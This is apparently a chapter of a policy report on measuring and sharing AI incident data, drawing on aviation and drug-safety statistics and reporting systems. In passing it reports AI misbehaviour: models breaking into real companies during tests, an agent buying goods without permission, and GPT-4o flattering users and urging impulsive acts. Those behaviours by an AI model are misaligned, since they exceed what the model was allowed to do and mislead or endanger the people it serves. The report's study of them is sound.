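According to the FAA's *Wildlife Strikes to Civil Aircraft in the United States, 1990–2024* (2025), the rate of reported strikes at American passenger airports more than tripled between 2000 and 2024, from 12.70 to 41.29 per 100,000 aircraft movements. The rate of strikes that damaged the aircraft barely changed, rising from 1.40 to 1.46. The FAA attributes much of the increase in reported strikes to better reporting, especially of small birds that rarely do any damage. The average weight of the birds in the reports fell from 0.76 kg to 0.27 kg over the same period.

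Although the average held steady, damaging strikes became more frequent above 1,500 feet, where an airport's efforts to keep birds away have little effect. At smaller airports without passenger service, the rate of damaging strikes rose by 77%.

These figures are rates, which allow for the amount of flying:

Incident rate = number of incidents / exposure

Suppose shoppers have a million conversations with the supermarket's recipe assistant in its first year and report 20 dangerous recipes. The next year they have 20 million conversations and report 200 dangerous recipes. Reports have risen tenfold, but use has risen twentyfold, so the reporting rate has fallen from 20 to 10 per million conversations.

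A newspaper could report a tenfold increase and the supermarket could reply that the rate had halved, and both would be correct. The total matters more to the doctors treating the shoppers, while the rate is a better guide to whether the assistant has improved. But the two years' rates are only comparable if shoppers were as likely to report a bad recipe in the second year as in the first. If they had become half as likely, that alone would explain the lower rate, and the assistant would be as dangerous as before.

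### Which exposure figures exist

The FAA can calculate these rates because it has counts of aircraft movements at each airport. AI developers mostly publish totals that show how popular their products are. OpenAI reported, for example, that in July 2025 about 700 million people were sending ChatGPT 18 billion messages a week. Such totals are too broad for most purposes because they include messages, such as requests for birthday poems, that couldn't lead to the kind of incident being counted. More detailed information exists, but Stanford HAI's *Adverse Event Reporting for AI* (2025) points out that private companies hold most of what is known about how AI systems perform after release.

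The choice of exposure figure can greatly change the incident rate. For example, Anthropic found four break-ins in roughly 481 million transcripts, or about one per 120 million. But only 9.2 million of those transcripts showed signs of internet access, which a model almost certainly needs to break into another company. Among those, the rate was one per 2.3 million. The second rate is more useful to a developer deciding whether to give a model internet access during a test.

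A useful exposure figure counts the occasions on which a particular failure could have happened.

| Kind of incident | Useful exposure figure | Who could supply it |
|---|---|---|
| The assistant forgets an allergy | Long conversations in which a shopper mentions an allergy, for each model version | The supermarket |
| An agent buys something without permission | Tasks in which the agent could make a payment | The deployer |
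| A model breaks into a real company during a test | Test runs with internet access | The developer |
| Someone is harmed by a privately run open-weight model | Conversations or tasks | Probably nobody |

Developers publish download counts for open-weight models, but one download might serve a single hobbyist or a business with a million customers. Companies may also object that detailed usage figures would help their competitors. Rounded figures would be enough for most purposes, because a 10% error matters little when reports have risen tenfold.

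### Finding signals without exposure figures

Analysts in medicine have long worked without good exposure figures. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) collects reports of harm from medicines in its Adverse Event Reporting System (FAERS). Manufacturers are required to report, while doctors and patients may do so voluntarily. A similar system, VAERS, covers vaccines. Neither system includes people who received a medicine or vaccine and felt fine, so analysts can't calculate a rate of harm from the reports alone.

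Instead, they can check whether one type of harm makes up an unusually large share of the reports about a drug. A common measure is the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), which would work in the same way for AI models:

PRR = [a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)]

- **a** is the number of reports of a particular harm involving the model of interest.
- **b** is the number of reports of all other harms involving that model.
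- **c** is the number of reports of the particular harm involving all other models.
- **d** is the number of reports of all other harms involving all other models.

Suppose an agency has received 2,000 reports about AI models, including 200 about Model A, the model behind the recipe assistant.

| | Dangerous advice about allergies | Other harms | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | a = 40 | b = 160 | 200 |
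| All other models | c = 90 | d = 1,710 | 1,800 |

Allergies account for 20% of Model A's reports (40 of 200) but 5% of reports about other models (90 of 1,800), so the PRR is 20% / 5% = 4. This result would easily meet a common drug-safety rule for closer review, which requires a PRR of at least 2, three or more reports, and statistical significance.

The ratio doesn't depend directly on how popular a model is. If Model A had twice as many users and they filed twice as many reports of every kind of harm, a and b would both double and the PRR would stay at 4.

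A high PRR justifies an investigation but doesn't prove that Model A is four times as dangerous. Stein and colleagues note that if an investigation confirms a drug is harmful, the FDA can require a new warning label or, in the extreme case, remove the drug from the market.

Publicity can distort the ratio in either direction. Suppose a newspaper runs a story about Model A and peanuts, and 80 more people remember similar experiences and report them. Then a rises to 120 and the PRR to 8.6, although the model hasn't changed. If the story is instead about Model A insulting people and prompts 600 reports of rudeness, b rises to 760. Allergies then make up only 5% of Model A's reports and the PRR falls to 1, so the warning about allergies disappears.

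Uneven reporting has similar effects. If Model A is popular in cooking apps and its rivals are mostly used to write software, it will receive more reports about allergies even if it handles allergies better than its rivals would. Analysts can reduce this problem by comparing only models used in cooking apps. They would also need to check whether most of the reports came from one conscientious supermarket.

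Another limitation is that the PRR compares models with each other. This is more serious for foundation models because they often share weaknesses. If they all forget allergies equally often, every model's PRR will be close to 1 and none will stand out.

Vaccine researchers can investigate a suspicious pattern using the Vaccine Safety Datalink, which draws on medical records from healthcare organisations. These records include people who were vaccinated and stayed well, so researchers can calculate real rates. The nearest equivalent for AI would be access to companies' logs, which would raise privacy problems.

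### Estimating how many incidents are in no database

A different method, capture-recapture, estimates how many incidents nobody has recorded. Biologists use it to count the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many have marks. With incidents, two databases take the place of the two catches:

N = n1 × n2 / m

Here N is the estimated total number of incidents, n1 and n2 are the numbers in each database, and m is the number that appear in both.

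Suppose one database has 300 incidents from last year, another has 200, and 60 are in both. The second database therefore contains 20% of the incidents in the first. If it also contains 20% of all incidents, the estimated total is 200 / 0.2 = 1,000. The two databases together contain 440 different incidents, so an estimated 560 are missing from both.

This only works if an incident's presence in one database doesn't make it more likely to be in the other. Databases that rely on the same newspapers don't meet this condition. Suppose there were 1,000 incidents, but newspapers covered only 400. The first database's editors find 300 of those 400, and the second's find 200. Even if they search independently, about 150 incidents will probably be in both, because the second database's editors find half of the 400 and therefore about half of the first's 300. The estimate is then 300 × 200 / 150 =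 400, which is the number of incidents the newspapers covered and leaves out the other 600.

The estimate can also be too high. If one database covers mainly the English-language press and the other mainly the Chinese press, few incidents will be in both, even if each is thorough. Editors will also undercount the overlap if they fail to notice that two differently worded records describe the same event. The databases must also define an incident in the same way, which rules out a simple comparison between the AI Incident Database and the OECD's much broader monitor.

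A better pair of sources would be two that incidents reach by different routes, for example news reports and hospital records. An agency that received reports from both deployers and users could also compare the two sets of reports, if it kept track of who reported each incident when it merged duplicates.

### How many wildlife strikes go unreported

Research on wildlife strikes shows how much an estimate of under-reporting can depend on the method. Wei and Heim cite a 2015 study by the wildlife expert Richard Dolbeer, estimating that 91% of wildlife strikes on commercial aircraft were reported to the FAA. But AviationPros' *Wildlife Strike Reporting Continues to Increase* (2015), about a report Dolbeer wrote for the FAA, puts the figure at 47% for 2009 to 2013.

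The two numbers probably measure different things. The earlier *Trends in Wildlife Strike Reporting, Part 1* (Dolbeer, 2009) used two methods that also gave very different results.

The first method started with 27 passenger airports that had well-established wildlife programmes. They reported an average of 29.23 strikes per 100,000 movements between 2004 and 2008. When Dolbeer combined them with all the other passenger airports, weighting each group by its traffic, the average was 11.29. He assumed that the 27 airports reported every strike and that the true rate was the same everywhere, which would mean that 39% of strikes were reported (11.29 / 29.23).

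This assumption may not hold, because the 27 airports also had 3.6 times as many damaging strikes per movement as other passenger airports in the same states. Damaging strikes are harder to overlook, so part of the difference may be real, perhaps because airports with many birds are more likely to hire a biologist. In that case, the 39% estimate is too low.

For the second method, Dolbeer obtained an engine manufacturer's list of birds that had been sucked into its engines and looked for each case in the FAA's database. He found 128 of 299 cases (43%) from 1990 to 1994 and 247 of 297 (83%) from 2004 to 2008. The reasoning is the same as in capture-recapture, with the manufacturer's list as an independent check. But a bird in an engine is much harder to miss than a sparrow that bounces off a wing, so the database probably contained less than 83% of all strikes in the later period.

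Wei and Heim don't explain how Dolbeer arrived at 91%. The figure may come from an update of the engine comparison, since it would continue the rise from 43% to 83%, but it is hard to reconcile with the comparison between airports. This uncertainty is a reason for caution in citing the figure as evidence of what an AI reporting system could achieve. Another reason is that AI incidents seldom leave physical evidence like the feathers from a bird strike.

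Dolbeer concluded in 2009 that even a 39% reporting rate was enough to track national trends, and he did not recommend making reports compulsory. AIN (2015), an aviation news site, said his later report reached the same conclusion. This is encouraging for AI because it means a reporting system can be useful without capturing every incident. But the FAA was receiving more than 7,500 reports a year by 2008 and knew how many flights there had been.

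Incomplete reports are much less useful for comparing companies. Among the 13 largest airlines, the reported rate ranged from 6.31 to 59.82 strikes per 100,000 movements. Differences in routes might explain some of that gap, but differences in reporting probably explain a lot of it. A ranking of AI developers by number of incidents would have the same problem.

### What the yearly AI counts show

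The most widely quoted counts of AI incidents come from the AI Incident Database. Stanford University's AI Index used it to count 233 incidents in 2024, 56% more than in 2023. The database has grown faster since then, and its editors assigned roughly 520 new incident numbers a year between March 2025 and mid-November 2026. The pace was still increasing in 2026, from about 49 a month between May and July to about 60 a month afterwards.

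A yearly total like the AI Index's can count incidents by when they happened, while the database's incident numbers show only when an editor added each record. A search for old cases, like the one in Kosovo's press, therefore adds new incident numbers even if incidents are not becoming more frequent. Totals for recent months are also incomplete because some incidents, such as the false tip to the Philadelphia police, take months to come to light.

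These counts show that hundreds of separate events a year now attract public attention, and they can reveal new kinds of failure, such as agents that misuse real websites. But readers can't tell from them how many incidents there are in total or whether AI is becoming more dangerous to use.

Using the counts to argue that AI is rapidly becoming safer would be just as misleading. By OpenAI's figures, the number of messages sent to ChatGPT grew more than fivefold in the year to July 2025, far faster than the number of recorded incidents. But many of those incidents involved deepfakes, cars or facial recognition, which have nothing to do with ChatGPT, and most of ChatGPT's mistakes would never have been reported in a newspaper.

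The wildlife data suggest that it is better to track severe incidents separately. If reports of people needing hospital treatment after following a chatbot's advice doubled in a year, better reporting would be a less convincing explanation than if reports of rude replies doubled. This method would still be less reliable for AI than for aircraft, because a doctor may never learn that a chatbot was involved.

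### A reporting system based on medicine

Counting incidents more accurately will require better reports. In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*, Gailmard, Spence and colleagues (2025) propose a government system for reporting AI "adverse events", a term they take from medicine. They reviewed 21 studies of American reporting systems and compared the design of 11 systems, including those for drugs, vaccines, aviation and cybersecurity.

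The medical systems developed largely in response to disasters. In the 1930s more than 100 people died after taking Elixir Sulfanilamide, which nobody had tested for safety. Congress then required manufacturers to provide evidence of safety before selling a drug, and in 1962 it also required them to report harmful reactions afterwards. Gailmard and colleagues think AI needs the same combination of testing before release and reporting after it.

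Gailmard and colleagues mainly borrow the division of duties in FAERS and in the FDA's system for medical devices. The main AI developers would have to report certain events, as drug manufacturers do, while businesses and users further down the supply chain could report voluntarily. The vaccine and drug systems also protect some people who report from civil lawsuits, and the proposal would offer AI companies a safe harbour if they reported promptly and had not been wilfully negligent.

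Existing voluntary reporting systems can miss many events and receive incomplete reports, even when they protect people from liability, so the proposal makes some reports compulsory. Broad reporting rules can give an agency more trivial cases than it can handle, so compulsory reports would at first cover only a narrow set of severe events, such as security breaches and safety-critical failures. The FDA's Sentinel Initiative, which monitors medical products, also began with narrow criteria and expanded later. Legislators would require regular reviews of the criteria for compulsory reports.

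Existing agencies would handle reports in their own fields to save money and avoid duplication. Reports of faults in AI medical devices, for example, would go to the FDA. Outside researchers would have access to anonymised data. RADAR, a partnership between academics and regulators that began in 1998, is a good precedent for this in medicine. It identified harmful reactions to cancer drugs and blood thinners that clinical trials and routine reports had missed, and did so faster than the FDA working alone.

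Starting with only severe events is sensible for an agency with few staff, but it might bring in only a handful of reports a year. The statistical methods that make medical reports useful, such as the proportional reporting ratio (PRR), need many reports about many kinds of harm. Most of the data would therefore have to come from voluntary reports, where under-reporting is likely to be worst. The forgotten allergies would probably be reported voluntarily, if at all.

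Gailmard and colleagues also acknowledge that reports can't show the size of a risk without figures on how widely people use a model and what they ask it to do, but they leave this problem unsolved. The simplest remedy would be to make developers submit usage figures, broken down by model version and broad type of use, with their incident reports. The agency could keep the details confidential and publish only the incident rates.

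## Sharing reports and getting failures fixed

An agency can learn from incident rates that a model has a problem, but it can't retrain the model, so the details have to reach someone who can act on them. For the recipe assistant, that could be the supermarket, the contractor that fine-tuned the model or the developer. Other industries have found several ways to get reports to the right people, and parts of each already exist for AI.

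### Three routes for a report

The simplest arrangement is a single intake point for many kinds of incident. Wei and Heim give the example of the National Response Center, which the US Coast Guard runs. If a freight train derails and leaks chemicals into a river, a witness can make one call to the centre without knowing which agency does what. The centre forwards the report to the Federal Railroad Administration because of the derailment and to the Environmental Protection Agency because of the leak.

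American AI users have no equivalent. The shopper with the peanut allergy could try the supermarket, the developer, a food regulator or a consumer agency, and each might refer her to another. FLARE-AI suggests recipients, but people mostly have to send the reports themselves. A central AI office would also find it harder to route reports than the Coast Guard does. A derailment clearly concerns the railway regulator, but the office couldn't tell from a bad recipe which model wrote it. It would need a register of which products use which models, or the power to ask the supermarket which model it used.

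The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses a tiered system instead. Countries collect reports from their own nuclear facilities and pass on only those that could be useful elsewhere. A mislabelled switch at one plant might be reported only to the national regulator, while a fault in a pump that many reactors use would also go to the IAEA. This filtering keeps the IAEA from being overwhelmed by minor reports, as the US vulnerability database was. Wei and Heim note that a country must generally have its own reporting system before it can join the IAEA's.

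AI has something like the top tier but little underneath it. The OECD's monitor covers the whole world, but it collects news stories rather than reports that national authorities have checked and filtered. Tiers could also work badly for foundation models, because a general flaw can look like a local one. The supermarket and the company with the meal planner might each treat the forgotten allergies as a fault in its own app, so neither would pass anything on. It would be safer for deployers to pass on every failure they can't trace to their own instructions, data or software.

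In cybersecurity, companies also warn each other through information sharing and analysis centres, or ISACs. Most ISACs serve one sector, such as banking or healthcare. A bank that spots a new kind of phishing email can alert other banks, which can block it before it reaches their staff. The warning goes directly to people who can use it, but those outside the ISAC may never see it.

| Arrangement | Who receives a report first | What goes further | Nearest AI equivalent |
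|---|---|---|---|
| National Response Center | One federal office | The report, to each agency responsible | None in the US |
| IAEA | A national authority | Lessons that apply in other countries | The OECD monitor, though it relies on the press |
| ISACs | The centre and its members | Warnings about threats | The Frontier Model Forum |

### The Frontier Model Forum and the AI-ISACs

In March 2025, the members of the Frontier Model Forum signed a voluntary agreement to share safety information. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI are taking part in the pilot. They exchange information about flaws such as jailbreaks, threats such as attempts to break into a model, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm, such as helping with biological weapons. Recipients can use the information only for listed safety and security purposes, so they can't, for example,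 use a rival's jailbreak in advertising. The Forum had to design the arrangement to comply with antitrust law, which restricts what competitors can tell each other.

According to the Forum, the first year led to concrete safety and security improvements at member companies, but its brief gives no examples. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that assesses AI companies' safety practices, judged that details of how the agreement was implemented and used were unclear (Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025)). Outsiders can't tell, for example, whether a jailbreak reported to Anthropic reaches Google within days.

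Events in the summer of 2026 provided better evidence that sharing can help. After OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face, other developers searched their own records and found similar incidents. But OpenAI's disclosure was a public announcement, not a report made under a sharing agreement. The episode also showed that members of any such agreement can pass on only what they have noticed. Anthropic couldn't have warned the others about its January break-in before August, because it didn't know about it.

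The Forum keeps the agreement narrow so that engineers receive information they can use. But this means the supermarket isn't a member, and the forgotten allergies are probably too mundane to qualify. The Forum wants to admit other frontier companies, explore sharing information with governments and distribute safety tools more widely.

It also argues that sharing information voluntarily should not trigger a legal duty to report it, because such a duty would discourage sharing. This is reasonable for a worrying test result, but it would be a bad rule for an incident that already meets the legal threshold for reporting, because a company could tell its competitors about the incident without telling the regulator.

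The US government has planned a broader body, an AI-ISAC, since July 2025. It would share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. Cybersecurity Dive reported that it would be the first ISAC for a technology rather than a sector. In February 2026 a draft memo was still circulating among agencies. Nextgov's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026) reports that Nick Andersen, a senior CISA official, didn't know when they would finish.

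Andersen hoped to prevent the industry from creating a parallel group, but a separate organisation was already using the name AI-ISAC. Its *Artificial Intelligence Information Sharing & Analysis Center Launches, Kennedy Space Center* (2025) announced its opening in Florida the previous October. IT-ISAC, the technology industry's own centre, would rather use the existing centres, as the title of its *Leverage Existing ISACs to Share AI Threat Information* shows. A hospital would then not have to join a second group. But a flaw in one model could affect hospitals, banks and supermarkets at once, so the existing centres would have to exchange information much more often.

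In July 2026 the White House also set up a group in which AI developers and providers of essential services share software vulnerabilities that AI systems have found (Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026)). The group might alert a hospital to a security hole in its booking software, but it would be less likely to warn that the hospital's chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine, because it covers flaws that AI finds in other software.

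### Common forms and multiple channels

Reports are easier to share when they use the same format. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) sets out the OECD's proposal for one. Perset and colleagues found 88 possible criteria in four existing resources, including the AI Incident Database and an international portal for product recalls. They kept the ten that appeared in at least three of the four and added 19 others that supplied missing details, for a total of 29.

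Only seven of the 29 are mandatory:

- a title
- a description of the incident
- how the AI system was related to it
- information about the person submitting the report
- supporting material
- the severity, on a scale from "hazard" to "disaster"
- the type of harm

The date, the country, the system's name and version, and the organisations that developed or deployed it are all optional. This suits a shopper who doesn't know which model an app uses, but a developer would know. Perset and colleagues allow authorities to make more criteria mandatory. Since people reporting an incident must already state their relation to it, an authority could require the version from companies and leave it optional for everyone else.

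In *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a Georgetown University CSET report, Dixon and Frase (2024) recommend three channels for reporting AI incidents. The law would require organisations to report certain incidents. Individuals and groups could report others voluntarily, usually to an agency or professional body. A "citizen" channel would take reports from the public, journalists and watchdogs. After the peanut incident, the developer might have a legal duty to report, an engineer at the supermarket could report what she knew voluntarily, and the shopper's sister could use the citizen channel.

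Dixon and Frase argue that any single reporting channel leaves gaps. They found that voluntary reporting in healthcare missed incidents and produced data that analysts couldn't compare. They therefore propose that one central authority set minimum requirements, which other agencies could adapt. For example, a hospital regulator could add questions about patients without changing the questions common to all AI reports.

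Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* describes a similar division. Companies would have to report deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving chemical, biological or nuclear materials, but reporting near misses would be voluntary. In one case from the article, an agent bought eggs when its user had asked it only to check prices. Under this proposal, the company could choose whether to report that incident.

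The citizen channel may be the hardest to make useful. Sidhu and colleagues found little work on how to help people without technical knowledge file reports. A shopper can describe what she ate and what the app recommended, but someone else will have to supply the technical details.

### Joining two records

An agency with several reporting channels will often receive more than one report of the same incident, which can be helpful if it recognises that they match. Wei and Heim cite research on wildlife strikes in which air traffic staff supplied 7% of the reports in the FAA's database and added information to another 7% that someone else had already submitted.

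Suppose a hospital reports an allergic reaction and the supermarket reports a dangerous recipe. An analyst may want to know whether these are the same event, whether they involve the same model as a report about the meal planner, and whether the two products failed for the same reason. Answering each question requires different fields in the reports.

| What the analyst wants to know | What both records must contain | Status in the OECD framework |
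|---|---|---|
| Is it the same event? | Date, place, product and harm, or a shared incident number | Type of harm is mandatory; date, country and product are optional; no field for a shared number |
| Is it the same model? | Developer, model name and exact version | Optional |
| Is it the same flaw? | A comparable account of the failure, ideally with a flaw number and steps to reproduce it | A general description is mandatory; steps to reproduce are optional; no field for a flaw number |
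| Has someone fixed it? | The action taken, its date and the version tested afterwards | Action taken is optional; no separate fields for its date or the test |

Two reports could therefore meet all of the OECD's mandatory requirements and still be impossible to link with confidence. Software that compares the descriptions might miss the link, because a hospital's account of a swollen throat may have few words in common with the supermarket's account of a software fault.

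Shared fields also need shared definitions. Sidhu and colleagues point out that the European Commission's form has separate fields for the start, end and detection of an incident but doesn't define them. The "end" could be when the supermarket fixed the assistant or when the shopper recovered. If one record gives the date of the meal and another gives the date an engineer found the conversation, a computer might treat one incident as two. Sidhu and colleagues mention the option of marking each date as known, estimated or unknown, which would make such errors easier to catch.

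Analysts don't need to give everyone access to the joined record. A hospital could send the date, the product and the type of reaction without the patient's name, and the agency could ask for more if it found a match. But even those details might identify a patient who had a rare reaction in a small town.

### Candid reports and lawsuits

Candour is riskiest for a company when its report describes a bad decision. Suppose the supermarket reports that a manager put off fixing the forgotten allergies for three months to avoid delaying a product launch. Another company could learn from this that it needs a rule for overriding launch dates, but the same information would also help the hospitalised shopper's lawyer prove what the supermarket knew.

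Hoefer thinks this problem grows as incident reports become more useful. In the physician survey, 72% said they would be more likely to report if the law kept reports out of court, which suggests that legal protection could help. But physicians may not do what they said they would, and a company's decision is different from a physician's. A large developer has lawyers to review each sentence of a report, and may have other reasons not to report, such as protecting its share price.

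California's suit against OpenAI in November 2026 will have made those lawyers more careful. The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators about far more incidents than it had made public. Some companies might respond by telling investigators less, while others might tell the public more because the gap looks bad.

Legislators could reduce the conflict by making reports privileged, which would keep them out of court. US law already treats the NTSB's conclusions about accidents similarly. The shopper's lawyer could still demand the logs and question the engineer, but couldn't use the supermarket's own analysis of what went wrong. That analysis, however, may contain the clearest evidence of the manager's decision. A company might also put embarrassing material into a report to hide it, so the privilege should not cover documents that existed before the report.

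Another option is to let recipients use reports only for certain purposes. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects American companies from some lawsuits when they share information about cyber threats, and limits how regulators can use that information. But Congress extended the law only until the end of January 2026, and the House then passed another extension to September, according to a newsletter from the think tank FDD (2026). In mid-November the law was again close to expiring, EconoTimes reported. A company is unlikely to write a candid report if its legal protection may lapse before anyone sues. Limiting use also means that a regulator may learn of serious misconduct from a report it can't act on. The FAA avoids this in aviation by excluding crimes and accidents from its promise to limit how it uses reports.

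A third possibility is to delay publication until the company has fixed the flaw. This protects users from attackers who might exploit it, but in the meantime people with allergies would keep asking the assistant for recipes. A company could also extend the secrecy by prolonging its investigation. A fixed publication date would help, with extensions only if an outside body agreed. Deployers would need an immediate private warning.

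Critics reasonably worry that such protections would conceal wrongdoing. Wei and Heim describe how manufacturers have used confidential settlements and broad court orders to keep product defects from the public. The best compromise may be to protect a company's analysis but not the basic facts, such as the dates, the model version, the injuries and the repair. The protection could also depend on what the company does after reporting. If the supermarket reported the flaw in March but didn't fix it, it would have a weak claim to protection when someone got hurt in June.

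### What a fix can mean

The word "fix" can refer to several different responses, some of which leave the original flaw in the model.

| Response | What it would mean for the recipe assistant | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Restriction | It stops suggesting recipes to anyone who mentions an allergy | Those shoppers lose the service, and a filter may miss unusual wording |
| Rollback | It goes back to the previous version of the model | Old flaws return, and the previous version may forget allergies too |
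| Retraining | The developer trains the model to keep track of allergies | It takes longer and may make something else worse |
| Withdrawal | The supermarket switches it off | Everyone loses the service |

The supermarket can restrict or withdraw the assistant by itself, but it usually needs the developer to retrain the model. In 2023 the National Eating Disorders Association, an American charity, took down its chatbot Tessa after the bot reportedly gave dieting advice that could harm people seeking help, as Dixon and Frase recount. The charity could do this without knowing exactly why Tessa had failed.

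A company can also combine responses. The supermarket might block recipes for allergic shoppers on the first day, roll back the model on the second and wait a month for a retrained version. If the public record listed the failure only as "fixed", readers couldn't tell which stage the supermarket had reached.

### The GPT-4o rollback

OpenAI went through several of these stages in April 2025, after an update made GPT-4o excessively flattering. It described the episode in a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The company finished releasing the update to ChatGPT users on Friday 25 April, watched the early reactions, and by Sunday had concluded that the model wasn't behaving as intended. Besides flattering people, the model encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

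Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the problem, a restriction that engineers could make in minutes. On Monday it began removing the faulty update itself by restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI traced the problem partly to a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which it thought had weakened another signal that limited flattery. The update had done well in automated tests, and people in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery before release and released the update anyway. The company later promised to treat such behaviour as a reason to stop a launch, even when the test scores looked good. It had considered this update too minor to announce in advance, and said it would announce updates more consistently.

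OpenAI responded quickly, but the conditions were unusually favourable. Anyone could notice the flattery within a few messages, and users posted examples online. OpenAI controlled both the model and ChatGPT, and it still had a working earlier version. The forgotten allergies would be harder to notice and might be present in every earlier version. If the supermarket ran an open-weight model, the developer couldn't roll it back.

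The episode also leaves open who should check whether a company keeps its promises. Users could tell that ChatGPT was flattering them less, but not whether OpenAI was giving its testers' doubts more weight before the next launch, and no outside body was responsible for finding out.

### Checking the fix and telling deployers

A company has to check its own repair first, because it has the logs and the model. The developer of the recipe assistant could save the conversations in which the model forgot a shopper's allergy, remove personal details, and rerun those conversations hundreds of times on each new version. It should also test new conversations, since a model might learn to handle the saved ones without improving on others.

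But a company has reasons to declare a problem solved or deny that it exists. Wei and Heim describe American car manufacturers that told the road safety regulator their vehicles had no defect. In one case, the manufacturer later recalled vehicles over the issue the regulator had identified. For serious AI incidents, an outside body could test the repaired model or check a sample of the developer's results. The Frontier Model Forum warns that a duty to report doesn't create the capacity to respond. The outside body would need enough staff and money to check repairs, beyond what is spent on collecting reports.

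The EU's AI Act gives regulators some power to require fixes. The Commission can require the developer of a general-purpose model to restrict, withdraw or recall it. Once the rules for high-risk systems apply, a provider that finds its system doesn't comply will have to correct, disable, withdraw or recall it, and inform the deployers.

Deployers may also miss a repair to a hosted model. Many stay on one dated version so that their product doesn't change unexpectedly. When the developer repairs the latest version, the supermarket's assistant could keep forgetting allergies until someone switches it to the new version. The developer can email the businesses that buy access from it, but it may not know about a small firm that gets the model through a cloud company or a contractor. Those intermediaries would have to pass the warning on, much as a car dealer forwards a recall notice. For open-weight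 models, a hub such as Hugging Face could show the warning on the model's download page, though people who already have a copy might never return to it.

A useful notice would include the affected versions, a description of the failure, a test for it and precautions to take until a repair is ready. The supermarket could then block recipes for allergic shoppers that afternoon. When the new version arrived, the supermarket would still need to run the test inside its own app, because its software might be deleting the start of long conversations before they reach the repaired model.
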